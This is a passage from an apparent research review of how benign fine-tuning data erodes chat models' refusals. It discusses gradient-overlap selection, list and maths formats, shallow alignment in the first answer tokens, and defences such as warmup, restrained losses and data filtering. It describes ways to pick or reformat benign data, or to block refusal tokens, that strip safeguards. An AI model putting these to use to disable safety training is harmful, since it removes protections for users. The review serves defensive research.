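The examples with the lowest overlap with the harmful anchor should be the safest under the first-order formula. In Alpaca, however, they did about as much damage as those with the highest overlap (53.1% against 46.6%, with a wide spread in both). In Dolly, the ranking was reversed. The 100 examples with the lowest overlap led to 47.9% and the 100 with the highest to 4.9%, less than random examples did. He et al. call this surprising and suspect confounding factors that the one-sided overlap does not capture.

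The two-sided score suggests one such factor, which is overlap with the safe anchor. Suppose an example has an overlap of −1 with the harmful anchor and −3 with the safe anchor, in arbitrary units. Training on it makes the harmful answers less probable, so it ranks near the bottom on the one-sided score. But training on it reduces the probability of the refusals more, so its two-sided score is −1 − (−3) = +2. Such an example would push the model away from refusing without pushing it towards the particular harmful answers in the anchor. Measuring how much the bottom-ranked examples overlap with the safe anchor would show whether they are like this.

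Examples within each end of a ranking may also resemble one another. The gradients of similar examples add up over a batch, while those of random examples partly cancel, so 100 similar examples can move the parameters further than 100 random ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bottom 100 of the two-sided ranking also come from an extreme, and on Alpaca they led to only 3.8%.

With the safe anchor included, high-scoring examples from Alpaca do the most damage, random ones less and low-scoring ones the least, as the formula predicts. On Dolly, the last two are reversed, with 17.5% for the lowest-scoring examples and 8.2% for random ones. Results vary enough between seeds that this reversal could be chance.

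The algebra for the first answer token implied that refusals in the model's usual wording should add almost nothing as a safe anchor. In a rough check using the hate-speech runs, a safe anchor made only of near-identical standard refusals led to 34.8% for the top 100 examples and 6.7% for the bottom 100. With varied refusals, the figures were 24.1% and 6.9%. The top figures have standard deviations of almost 20 points, but there is no sign here that the safe anchor needs unusual wording to be useful. Its benefit therefore more likely comes from later tokens and normalisation.

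### Lists and mathematics

Many of the selected examples look alike. With the illegal-activities anchor, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were requests for a list. With the hate-speech anchor, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions. About half of the top Dolly answers began in list form, and the hidden-state ranking selected only lists from Alpaca.

To see how much these formats explain, He and colleagues selected examples by keywords in the instruction, such as "Give a list of" or "Calculate", without using gradients. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples from Alpaca led to 39.4% harmful compliance, and on 100 random mathematics examples to 56.3%, compared with 13.0% for random examples of every kind. Keyword selection therefore produces most of the increase in harmful compliance that the two-sided score does. Rewriting the answers of random examples as lists also raised harmful compliance,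 so the format itself seems to matter, not only the kind of request that tends to get a list.

The cosines with harmful gradients fit this pattern only partly. Training on 100 random GSM8K problems did about as much damage (41.0%) as training on lists, although the problems' average cosine was a fifth as large (0.01 against 0.05). The cosine separates random data, whose average is negative, from the more damaging lists and GSM8K problems, but it does not separate lists from GSM8K problems.

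GSM8K also provides a test in which format varies little, because all its answers are short worked solutions to school math problems. Here the 100 highest-scoring examples led to 53.4%, random ones to 41.0% and the lowest-scoring to 19.4%. The highest-scoring and random sets both raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 18.4% to 21.0%, so how much the model learned about the task doesn't explain the gap in damage between them. The lowest-scoring set raised accuracy only to 19.2%, so it may have done less damage partly because it taught the model less. The order of the three sets is some evidence that the score detects more than the difference between lists and prose, but not strong evidence, because the standard deviations for the random and lowest-scoring sets are 17.5 and 16.0 points. The result may also be particular to Llama-2, since fine-tuning on GSM8K left refusals nearly intact in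 most of the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested.

### Low-overlap data on a newer model

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues tested whether data needs high overlap to do damage. They used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model, one trained further on 256 refusals, and one trained further on about 10,000. They ranked Alpaca examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and the gradient of harmful examples, then fine-tuned each version on the 100 examples with the lowest similarity or on 100 random ones. They measured harmful compliance rates on the HEx-PHI requests, with GPT-4o mini as judge.

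| Starting model | Before | 100 random examples | 100 lowest-overlap examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| With about 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that overlap affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for damage to occur. The first claim has decent support. Low-overlap data did less damage in all three models, by 24 and 29 points in two of them. The 9-point gap in the third is less convincing because the experiments used two seeds, and elsewhere the paper reports 59.6% for the same model after 100 Alpaca examples, which would shrink the gap to 5 points. The comparison also has no figures for high-overlap examples, so it cannot show how much more damage they would do than random ones.

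The claim that overlap is unnecessary is harder to accept, because the ranking, as Guo and colleagues describe it, uses only the harmful reference. An example near the bottom may still push the model strongly away from refusals, and the lowest examples in this one-sided ranking had already turned out to be dangerous in Llama-2. The 100 Alpaca examples with the lowest two-sided scores left Llama-2-7B-Chat at 3.8%. The same selection on Llama-3.1 would be a fairer test of whether overlap is necessary.

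The training also damaged the model's general abilities. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered the released model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its margin over chance in about 25 training steps. The first-order formula assumes small steps, and a model that has changed this much may lose its refusals whatever the direction of the change. With LoRA, 100 Alpaca examples left MMLU at 68.2% and harmful compliance at 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. The LoRA runs used a different learning rate and batch size, so LoRA alone may not explain the difference.

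General damage to the model doesn't fully explain the loss of refusals either. The same full fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's harmful compliance from 7.3% to 63.6% but lowered its MMLU score by less than 5 points, so a model can lose most of its refusals while keeping most of its knowledge. We don't know whether low-overlap data would do the same to Qwen, because the comparison between levels of overlap covers only Llama.

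### How much depends on the training settings

In the first-order formula, the learning rate multiplies the overlap, so the training settings should matter as well as the data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that poor settings cause much of the damage that others had blamed on fine-tuning itself. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on all of Dolly while varying the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The harmful compliance rate on AdvBench was 16.0% with their standard settings and 4.6% with their best. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca instead, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%. The model's general helpfulness scores stayed roughly level, so the lower rates were not simply a result of the model learning less.

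Better settings also reduced other models' compliance with harmful requests, but did not eliminate it. After training on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B's compliance rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% and Phi-3's from 49.0% to 18.3%. The benefit was smaller on WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that disguise their purpose, where the Llama model's rate fell from 57.5% to 48.9%.

Kim and colleagues reduced the damage further by keeping a running average of the parameters during training, which holds the model closer to where it started. The rate fell to 2.7% for Dolly and 3.1% for Alpaca. They also found that models whose parameters had moved further from their original values tended to comply with more harmful requests.

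In another experiment, they added random noise to the original model's weights without any training. As the noise grew, refusals disappeared while general ability declined only slowly. A random change to billions of parameters has almost no overlap with any particular gradient, so this damage cannot come from resemblance to harmful data. Random and low-overlap examples plausibly do damage for a similar reason, since training on almost anything changes the parameters and refusals break down sooner than other abilities do.

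None of this explains why one dataset does more damage than another under the same settings, and the differences can be extreme. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from ORCA, an instruction dataset built on explanations from GPT-4, harmful compliance was 0.0%, and with 50,000 examples it was 0.2%. Both models were about as helpful as the one trained on Alpaca.

Training settings probably affect how large the gap between high- and low-overlap data looks. He and colleagues found that the top 100 GSM8K examples did much less damage with batches of 50 than with batches of 10 or 20. They suggest that small batches follow the gradients of individual examples more closely. But five epochs over 100 examples take 50 steps with batches of 10 and only 10 with batches of 50, so the damage may have been smaller simply because the model trained less.

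One of their checks does favour the first-order account. After one epoch, or five steps with batches of 20, harmful compliance was 48.8% with the top-ranked examples and 7.3% with the bottom-ranked ones. After five epochs, the rates were 54.8% and 6.5%. Most of the damage and most of the gap therefore appeared in the first five steps, when gradients from the original model should be the most accurate guide.

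### Damaging data found without harmful examples

Damaging benign examples can also be found without comparing them to harmful data. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers within benign datasets and found that fine-tuning on them severely weakened refusals. But examples can do damage without being outliers or having high overlap with harmful data. When Guo and colleagues trained their three Llama-3.1 models on the 100 examples ranked lowest as outliers, harmful compliance still reached 62 to 71%. In the model with the most refusal training, these examples did more damage than random ones.

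Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found damaging data by looking for examples that resemble one another. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by the hidden states of Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of lists. The resulting model was 15.7% more harmful than one fine-tuned on the 100 examples closest to harmful data in hidden state. In Dolly, the difference was 16.3% for a cluster in which many answers sort names into categories or list a few items.

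Their explanation is that a model overfits when its training examples are too uniform. Uniform examples also have similar gradients, which reinforce one another over a batch. Since a high-overlap selection is itself fairly uniform, part of its damage may come from that uniformity rather than from its relation to harmful data. The random selections by He and colleagues do not control for this. A fair control would be 100 examples that resemble one another just as closely but have low two-sided scores.

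### Similarity to the original safety training

Fine-tuning data can also resemble the examples from which the model learned to refuse. Hsiung and colleagues suspected that this resemblance makes refusals more fragile. Meta has not released the safety data used to train Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the researchers built their own chat models. They trained base models on 52,000 ordinary conversations and 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples, which paired harmful prompts with Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers.

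For each fine-tuning dataset, they prepared three versions of the safety data: the examples most similar to that dataset, the least similar, and a random selection. They measured similarity as the cosine between hidden states at the end of the answer, not as gradient overlap. They then fine-tuned the models and measured harmful compliance on the HEx-PHI requests. The table shows the results with 5,000 safety examples for the two large benign datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum (chat conversations with summaries).

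| Model and fine-tuning data | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, Alpaca | 76.0% | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SAMSum | 81.7% | 79.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Alpaca | 65.7% | 66.3% | 62.3% |
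| Gemma-2-9B, SAMSum | 64.7% | 63.7% | 58.3% |

The largest gap here is 10.3 points, for Llama-2-13B on SAMSum, and Hsiung and colleagues highlight it in the 2026 conference version. The experiments allow 32 comparisons between the most and least similar safety data, counting both amounts of safety data and two further fine-tuning sets, one of 100 lists and one of 100 harmful examples. The least similar data left the model safer in 31 of the 32 comparisons, by a median of about 5 points.

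Some of this difference existed before fine-tuning. With 5,000 safety examples, the Llama-2-13B models trained on the most similar data started at 16.7% on average, and those trained on the least similar started at 10.3%. For Gemma-2-2B, the starting rates were 32.3% and 23.3%. Only the Llama-2-7B models started level, and their gaps on the two benign datasets were 3 to 5 points. The amount of safety data mattered more. With all 7,774 safety examples, Llama-2-7B reached 32.3% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower than with any selection of 5,000.

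This finding need not contradict the two-sided score, which counts resemblance to refusals as protection, because the two rely on different measures. Unlike similarity of hidden states, gradient overlap takes the errors into account. If a benign example produces hidden states like those of a refusal example but its answer complies, the errors may well point in opposite directions. If they do, the product formula gives a negative overlap with the refusal, and training on the benign example would undo part of what the model learned from the refusal.

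The ORCA result is harder to reconcile with the idea that higher overlap does more damage. When Kim and colleagues compared their three datasets with a public safety dataset, ORCA was the most similar, scoring 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.005 for Alpaca and 0.002 for Dolly. Yet ORCA did almost no damage. Kim and colleagues regard all three values as too small to explain much. The public dataset is also not the one Meta used to train Llama-2, so ORCA's similarity to it is weak evidence of how similar ORCA is to the data Meta used.

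### Removing high-overlap data

If high-overlap examples cause damage, leaving them out should protect the model. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tried this on Tulu 3, a training set of 939,343 examples that developers use to turn base models into chat models. They computed the examples' gradients in the last four layers of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and compared them with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest overlap and trained Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B on the rest.

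They measured safety under two kinds of attack designed to overcome refusals, so the rates are higher than for plain harmful requests. Under the first kind, removing 20% of the data by overlap lowered harmful compliance from 47.7% to 37% in the Qwen model, from 38% to 30% in the Llama model and from 48% to 41% in the OLMo model. When a language model instead chose which 20% to remove by reading the text for unsafe content, the rates were 47.3%, 39% and 46%. Removing 20% at random also worked less well than removing by overlap, so the benefit does not come from the smaller dataset.

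This supports the link between overlap and damage at a much larger scale than 100 examples, and with gradients from a different model than the one the researchers trained. But removing the highest-overlap fifth of the data left most of the harmful compliance, which suggests that the damage is spread more widely than the Alpaca experiments imply.

The method also used only harmful answers as its reference, yet it did better than removal by the two-sided score. This reverses the order that He and colleagues found in Alpaca and Dolly. Reddy and colleagues used thousands of harmful answers instead of ten, grouped them into clusters instead of taking one average, and computed gradients over whole answers instead of the first ten tokens. Any of these changes could have made the one-sided overlap more reliable. Reddy and colleagues gave the two-sided score a larger anchor too, but their experiment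 does not separate the effects of clustering and whole-answer gradients.

An earlier test in the same paper helps check whether overlap measures only format. It compared 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws to 6,000 closely matched pieces without them. Training on the flawed code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In a Mistral model trained on the flawed code, a flawed piece overlapped more with the model's harmful answers than a sound piece did in 87% of random pairs. The figure was 60% in a Qwen model trained the same way, and chance is 50%. Because the two sets of code look so similar, format cannot easily account for the Mistral result. But the gradients come from models that had already trained on the flawed code, so the test detects a trace of the damage after training rather than predicting it.

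The examples that Reddy and colleagues removed from Tulu 3 only partly match the earlier pattern of lists and mathematics. Their method removed 7.9%, 19.4% and 17.2% of three mathematics collections, all below the overall rate of 20%. From these collections, it tended to remove arithmetic word problems and keep problems that involve setting up equations. It also removed programming examples more often when they asked for a simple function, which the answer provides immediately. Reddy and colleagues suggest that such direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance, but they did not test this by removing only direct answers.

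## Evidence from the first tokens of the answer

Safety training changes a chat model mainly in the first few words of its answers. Fine-tuning on either benign or harmful data produces its largest gradients at those same words. There is good evidence that much of the damage to refusals happens there, but weaker evidence that it happens because benign answers begin like harmful ones.

### Shallow alignment

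Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two chat models, from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, with the base models from which their developers had made them. They took the 330 HEx-PHI requests and paired each with a harmful answer, written by a GPT-3.5 Turbo model that had lost its refusals. Both versions of a model then read the request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and predicted token $k$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two predictions are:

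$$D_k = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero if the predictions agree. In both families, $D_k$ was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model would. This pattern is called shallow alignment. As a result, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer in 42.1% of cases when the researchers supplied the first 5 tokens of one, and in 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

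The two chat models also refuse in very few ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Starting with such words makes even a base model look safe. The Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely.

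Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse after the first few tokens. Human-written demonstrations hardly ever start on a harmful answer and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which soon nearly all open with a refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) formalizes this argument, proving that if a model tends to continue consistently with what it has already written, the gradients of safety training stay concentrated on the early positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also points to weak gradients at later positions as the cause. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as established that safety training mainly affects the first tokens in current models. But this isn't inevitable, since the same paper describes a model trained to assess a conversation before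 deciding how to respond, in which the effect of safety training is spread over the whole assessment.

If refusals are fragile because alignment is shallow, training that extends deeper into the answer should make them sturdier. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In about half of the training cases, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal to teach the model to break off. When they then started the model's answer with five harmful tokens, it answered harmfully in only 2.8% of cases. Benign fine-tuning also did less damage. Harmful compliance after training on the SAMSum summaries was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without the extra training. After SQL Create Context, which pairs plain-language questions with database queries, it was 3.8%, compared with 15.4%. The extra training also included ordinary refusals, so the improvement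 may not be entirely due to depth. However, 256 extra ordinary refusals did not protect Llama-3.1 in Guo and colleagues' harsher fine-tuning runs.

### Which words carry the difference

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the tokens on which an aligned model and its base model differ most. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answered a set of harmful questions safely. The researchers ran those answers through both models and averaged the difference in probability for each token $v$ over all questions and positions:

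$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big].$$

The ten highest-ranked tokens were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Most of them appear in stock refusals, but they are also everyday words, so training on benign data could affect them too. "I'd be happy to help" and "I'm sorry" both start with "I", so training a model to drop the first phrase could also make "I" less likely at the start of a refusal.

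To test whether these tokens affect safety, the researchers changed the logits of the top 50 as the model wrote. Adding 5 to each logit, which multiplies a token's odds relative to an unboosted token by about 150, lowered harmful compliance on the JailbreakBench requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the 50 tokens raised compliance to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens left it at 34 to 35%. The large drop is unsurprising because boosting "I" and "cannot" this much nearly forces a refusal. The small rise is harder to interpret. Elsewhere, the paper reports a rate of only 3.0% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same benchmark, so this test seems to have used the base model, which has few refusals for blocking to remove.

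During fine-tuning on school mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, the probability of these tokens on harmful requests fell from epoch to epoch, and so did the share of safe answers. The logits dropped at all of the first four answer positions. But the paper reports no such measurement for purely benign data, which did little damage in its experiments. After fine-tuning on 5,000 news articles with topic labels, the harmful compliance rate on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, rose from 7.0% to 8.0%. When 5% of the examples were harmful, it reached 93.0%.

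Wang, Shi and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the probabilities of the 50 tokens close to their original values during training. With 10% harmful examples among the news articles, the full method lowered harmful compliance on the StrongREJECT requests from 83.7% to 5.8%. Singling out the tokens accounted for only part of this drop. A penalty on the whole vocabulary lowered the rate to 36.7%, and restricting it to the 50 tokens and weighting them by $d(v)$ lowered it to 18.9%. Most of the remaining improvement came from changing the reference so that the original model also made predictions without seeing the request.

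### Gradient size by position

Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and measured the size of the gradient at each token position in the answers. The model gave the first few tokens of the harmful answers very low probabilities, so the loss and the gradient were much larger there than at later positions. The model's predictions also changed most at the start of its answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

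The first few answer tokens also had by far the largest gradients in two benign datasets, SQL Create Context and SAMSum, for a reason unrelated to harm. Llama-2-7B-Chat has learned to open its answers to ordinary requests with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", and assigns them very high probability. The answers in these datasets start directly with the SQL query or the summary, so the model assigns a low probability to the correct first word.

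The damage also came early. After 10 steps, harmful compliance was 13.6% for SQL Create Context and 22.1% for SAMSum, compared with 14.9% and 25.5% after more than 600 steps. Roughly nine-tenths of the rise came in the first 10 steps, when the gradients on the opening words were largest. Most of the damage from the Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected also came early, in the first five steps.

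### What the overlap score reads

He et al. compute gradients from only the first 10 tokens of each answer, reasoning that these usually show whether a model declines or helps. The measurements by position suggest why they found those gradients more informative. Most of a harmful answer's gradient comes from its opening, and the many later tokens add small terms that relate more to subject matter.

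He and colleagues give figures only for gradients from the first 10 tokens and the first 5. Fine-tuning on the 100 top-ranked examples led to 54.8% harmful compliance with 10 tokens and 44.8% with 5, while the bottom-ranked examples led to about 6% either way. They report no comparison with whole answers, but Reddy and colleagues' filter worked on a much larger dataset using gradients from whole answers, so a useful score doesn't require stopping at 10 tokens.

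He and colleagues' score uses only the gradients of an answer's first ten tokens, which limits what it can detect. Ten tokens cover "1." and a few words of a list, or most of the first sentence of a stock refusal, so the score mainly compares openings. This helps explain why it selects so many lists. The score's success also can't show that openings matter more than the rest of the answer, because the score excludes the rest.

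### Rewriting answers as lists

He and colleagues tested the effect of format directly. They took 100 random Alpaca examples, kept the requests, and rewrote the answers as numbered or bulleted lists, in some cases just by putting "1." in front. Averaged over five runs, harmful compliance after fine-tuning rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, with standard deviations of 8.6 and 5.4 points.

This isolates the effect of the answer's format. The rewritten answers weakened refusals more than the 100 Alpaca examples whose requests had asked for a list (39.4%). A list is less expected when the user hasn't asked for one, so the model has more to learn from it.

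The experiment does not show why the format matters. The rewritten answers resemble the numbered steps of many harmful answers, but they are also unexpected and resemble one another, and all three properties changed together. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the opening "1." from that of the rest of the list.

### Two explanations

According to the shared-openings explanation, benign answers weaken refusals because they start the same way as harmful answers. Training on "1." after a harmless request makes "1." more likely after a harmful one, in place of a refusal. He et al. suggest something like this when they write that their selected data may shift the first words from an apology to "1. The first step is". Their sample answers fit this explanation, since models fine-tuned on the selected examples answered harmful requests with numbered lists. But several of those requests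 were for steps or a tutorial, so any model willing to answer them would be likely to write a list.

Qi, Panda and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for why benign data weakens refusals. When the model gives low probability to the opening words of the training answers, the first training steps change its predictions for those words too much, which also weakens its refusals. This could happen even if the answers don't resemble harmful ones. The hypothesis needs one adjustment for AdamW, the optimizer they used. AdamW rescales the gradients, so the large gradients on the opening words mainly determine what the first step changes, and the learning rate determines the size of the step.

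If shared openings are the cause, damage should depend on how harmful answers begin and be greatest on harmful requests that call for the same kind of answer. Smaller first steps should help little as long as the model still learns the same openings. If surprise is the cause, any opening to which the model assigned low probability can do damage, and smaller first steps should prevent much of it. The explanations overlap because, in the logit arithmetic for the first token, an answer that opens with "1" scores high only if the model gave "1" a low probability, so even a shared opening needs some surprise to have an effect.

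### Restraining change at the opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a loss that holds back change at early positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by a weight,

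$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)^{\beta_t}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was then. A larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was at the start of fine-tuning, its weight is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore still learn the rest of the answer almost normally.

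They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, a common practice called warmup, so that the earliest steps would not break the model before the restraint took effect. An ablation separates the effects of the two measures. The table gives Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance rate, which was 1.5% before fine-tuning.

| Training | SAMSum | SQL Create Context | 100 harmful examples |
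|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 23.4% | 15.4% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary loss with warmup | 3.8% | 3.3% | 89.4% |
| Restrained loss | 23.1% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| Restrained loss with warmup | 3.2% | 3.2% | 4.6% |

Qi, Panda and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the restrained loss. This is true for the harmful examples, where warmup alone did nothing. But on the two benign datasets, warmup alone removed nearly all of the damage, and on SAMSum the restrained loss without warmup did not help.

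The restrained loss has since had mixed results. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested it on three newer models in *When Style Breaks Safety*. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 list-style examples raised harmful compliance by 28.0 points with the ordinary loss and by 0.5 with the restrained one. On Dolly, harmful compliance rose by 41.6 points with the ordinary loss and fell by 2.2 with the restrained one. Reduced learning explains some of this difference. On the list data, the restrained model's answers improved by only 2.9 points in comparisons with GPT-4o's, while the ordinary model's improved by 8.6. On Dolly, however, the restrained model improved more than the ordinary one. The restrained loss failed in one case, when Gemma-3-12B was trained to write Shakespearean English. Harmful compliance then rose by 26.7 points, compared with 16.0 under the ordinary loss. The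 restrained loss also gave limited protection in Wang, Shi and colleagues' tests on data that was 10% harmful.

Changing the data can also protect the opening. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added the first six tokens of each answer to the request and left the answer unchanged. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, Llama-2-7B-Chat responded safely to 94.9% of the HEx-PHI requests, compared with 69.1% after ordinary training. Its predictions on harmful requests moved less than after ordinary training over the first four tokens, and about as much over the next four. This is good evidence that the damage depends on the opening. But it doesn't decide between the two explanations, because a model learns little from an opening already given in the request, whether or not that opening is shared. The restrained loss again had almost no effect on SAMSum (69.7%), as in the original tests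 without warmup.

### Which explanation the results favour

The warmup result is the strongest evidence for the surprise explanation. Warmup over 10 steps removes about five steps' worth of movement from a run of more than 600 steps, and the model learned both tasks as well as before. It still learned to write the same kinds of openings but kept most of its refusals. The content of the datasets also supports this explanation, since a database query typically opens with "SELECT", which is an unlikely start for a harmful answer to a HEx-PHI request.

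Differences between models are also consistent with this explanation. The Gemma chat model is also shallowly aligned, yet fine-tuning on SAMSum and SQL Create Context left it at 2.0% and 2.8%, close to its original 1.8%. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained it with a quarter of the learning rate they used for Llama-2. A higher learning rate also did more damage in the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues. Fine-tuning on Alpaca with a batch size of 128 led to 16.1% at a learning rate of 0.00002 and 34.2% at 0.00005. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the first-order formula for overlap also predicts more damage from larger steps.

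Benign data chosen without any harmful reference is another problem for the shared-openings explanation. The outliers that Guan and colleagues selected, mainly for their large gradients, did about as much damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat as examples chosen by the two-sided score. Some of the examples that He and colleagues selected are not lists, either. With the hate-speech anchor, the top Alpaca examples include bare answers such as "8" and "5.1429", which have little in common with a harmful answer except the lack of pleasantries.

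Surprise doesn't explain everything, however. He et al. divide each gradient by its length, so their score can't favour examples just because their gradients are large. Something in the direction of the gradients must separate very damaging Alpaca examples from nearly harmless ones.

Xiao and colleagues also found that the harm from fine-tuning depends on style, as expected if shared openings cause it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples in list or poem style and tested it on harmful requests in several styles. Harmful compliance rose most sharply where the training and test styles matched. List training weakened refusals the most overall, including on requests in other styles. The effect of matching styles may come from the requests instead of the answers, because both the training and the test requests contained phrases such as "Create a list to". Poems also have no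 standard first word, so the model may be learning to comply with a style more than to use a particular opening.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits both explanations. With the harmless answers held fixed, the damage depended strongly on whether the model initially tended to refuse the harmless requests paired with them. But even a large mismatch between that tendency and the training answers did not always weaken refusals elsewhere.

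One more control could distinguish the explanations in the list experiment. The same 100 Alpaca answers would open with an equally unexpected marker that harmful answers never use. If harmful compliance still rose to around 55%, surprise or uniformity would be enough to explain the effect of lists. If it stayed near 13%, the resemblance to harmful answers would matter.

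## Evidence from the model's internal states

A chat model computes the first word of its answer from its internal state at the last token of the chat template. Benign fine-tuning changes this state, as expected if it weakens refusals by changing how answers open. But a few tokens earlier, at the end of the request, the state still separates harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as it did before fine-tuning.

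### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that when they left out the template tokens that normally follow a request, chat models refused far fewer harmful requests, even though the requests were complete. Refusal therefore seemed to form at the template tokens, at least in some cases. To see what changes between the end of the request and the end of the template, the researchers compared the model's hidden states at the last token of each.

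Models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a difference between the two groups' hidden states could reflect either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by collecting harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They then checked whether the hidden states for each of these requests were closer to those for correctly refused harmful requests or correctly answered harmless ones. At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, even if the model went on to answer a harmful request. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model refused, so a harmful request that it answered lay near the harmless requests that it answered.

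The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, taken at the request's last token. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 its cosine with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Yet adding either direction to the hidden states for a harmless request makes the model refuse it. To distinguish the two directions' effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

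The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than make refusal words likely, since "Certainly" is the opposite of a refusal word. The unchanged "No" is harder to interpret because it is both the correct reply and a word that expresses refusal. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for a harmful request, where the correct reply is "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues, replying to a reader's question about this, wrote that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that mean refusal. This agrees with the finding that safety training mainly affects how answers begin.

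They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal at the end of the request barely changed. Because their fine-tuning data was openly harmful, this result doesn't establish whether the same holds for benign data.

### A probe that stays fixed

Cao and colleagues studied that case with their 138 fine-tuned models. They used three general instruction datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca) and two sets of exam-style problems (GSM8K in mathematics and MedQA in medicine). They fine-tuned eight chat models with LoRA on each of the five datasets, using three random seeds, which gave 120 models. Each LoRA run lasted 200 steps of eight examples and changed only the attention weights. The other 18 models came from full fine-tuning of two of the chat models on the three instruction datasets.

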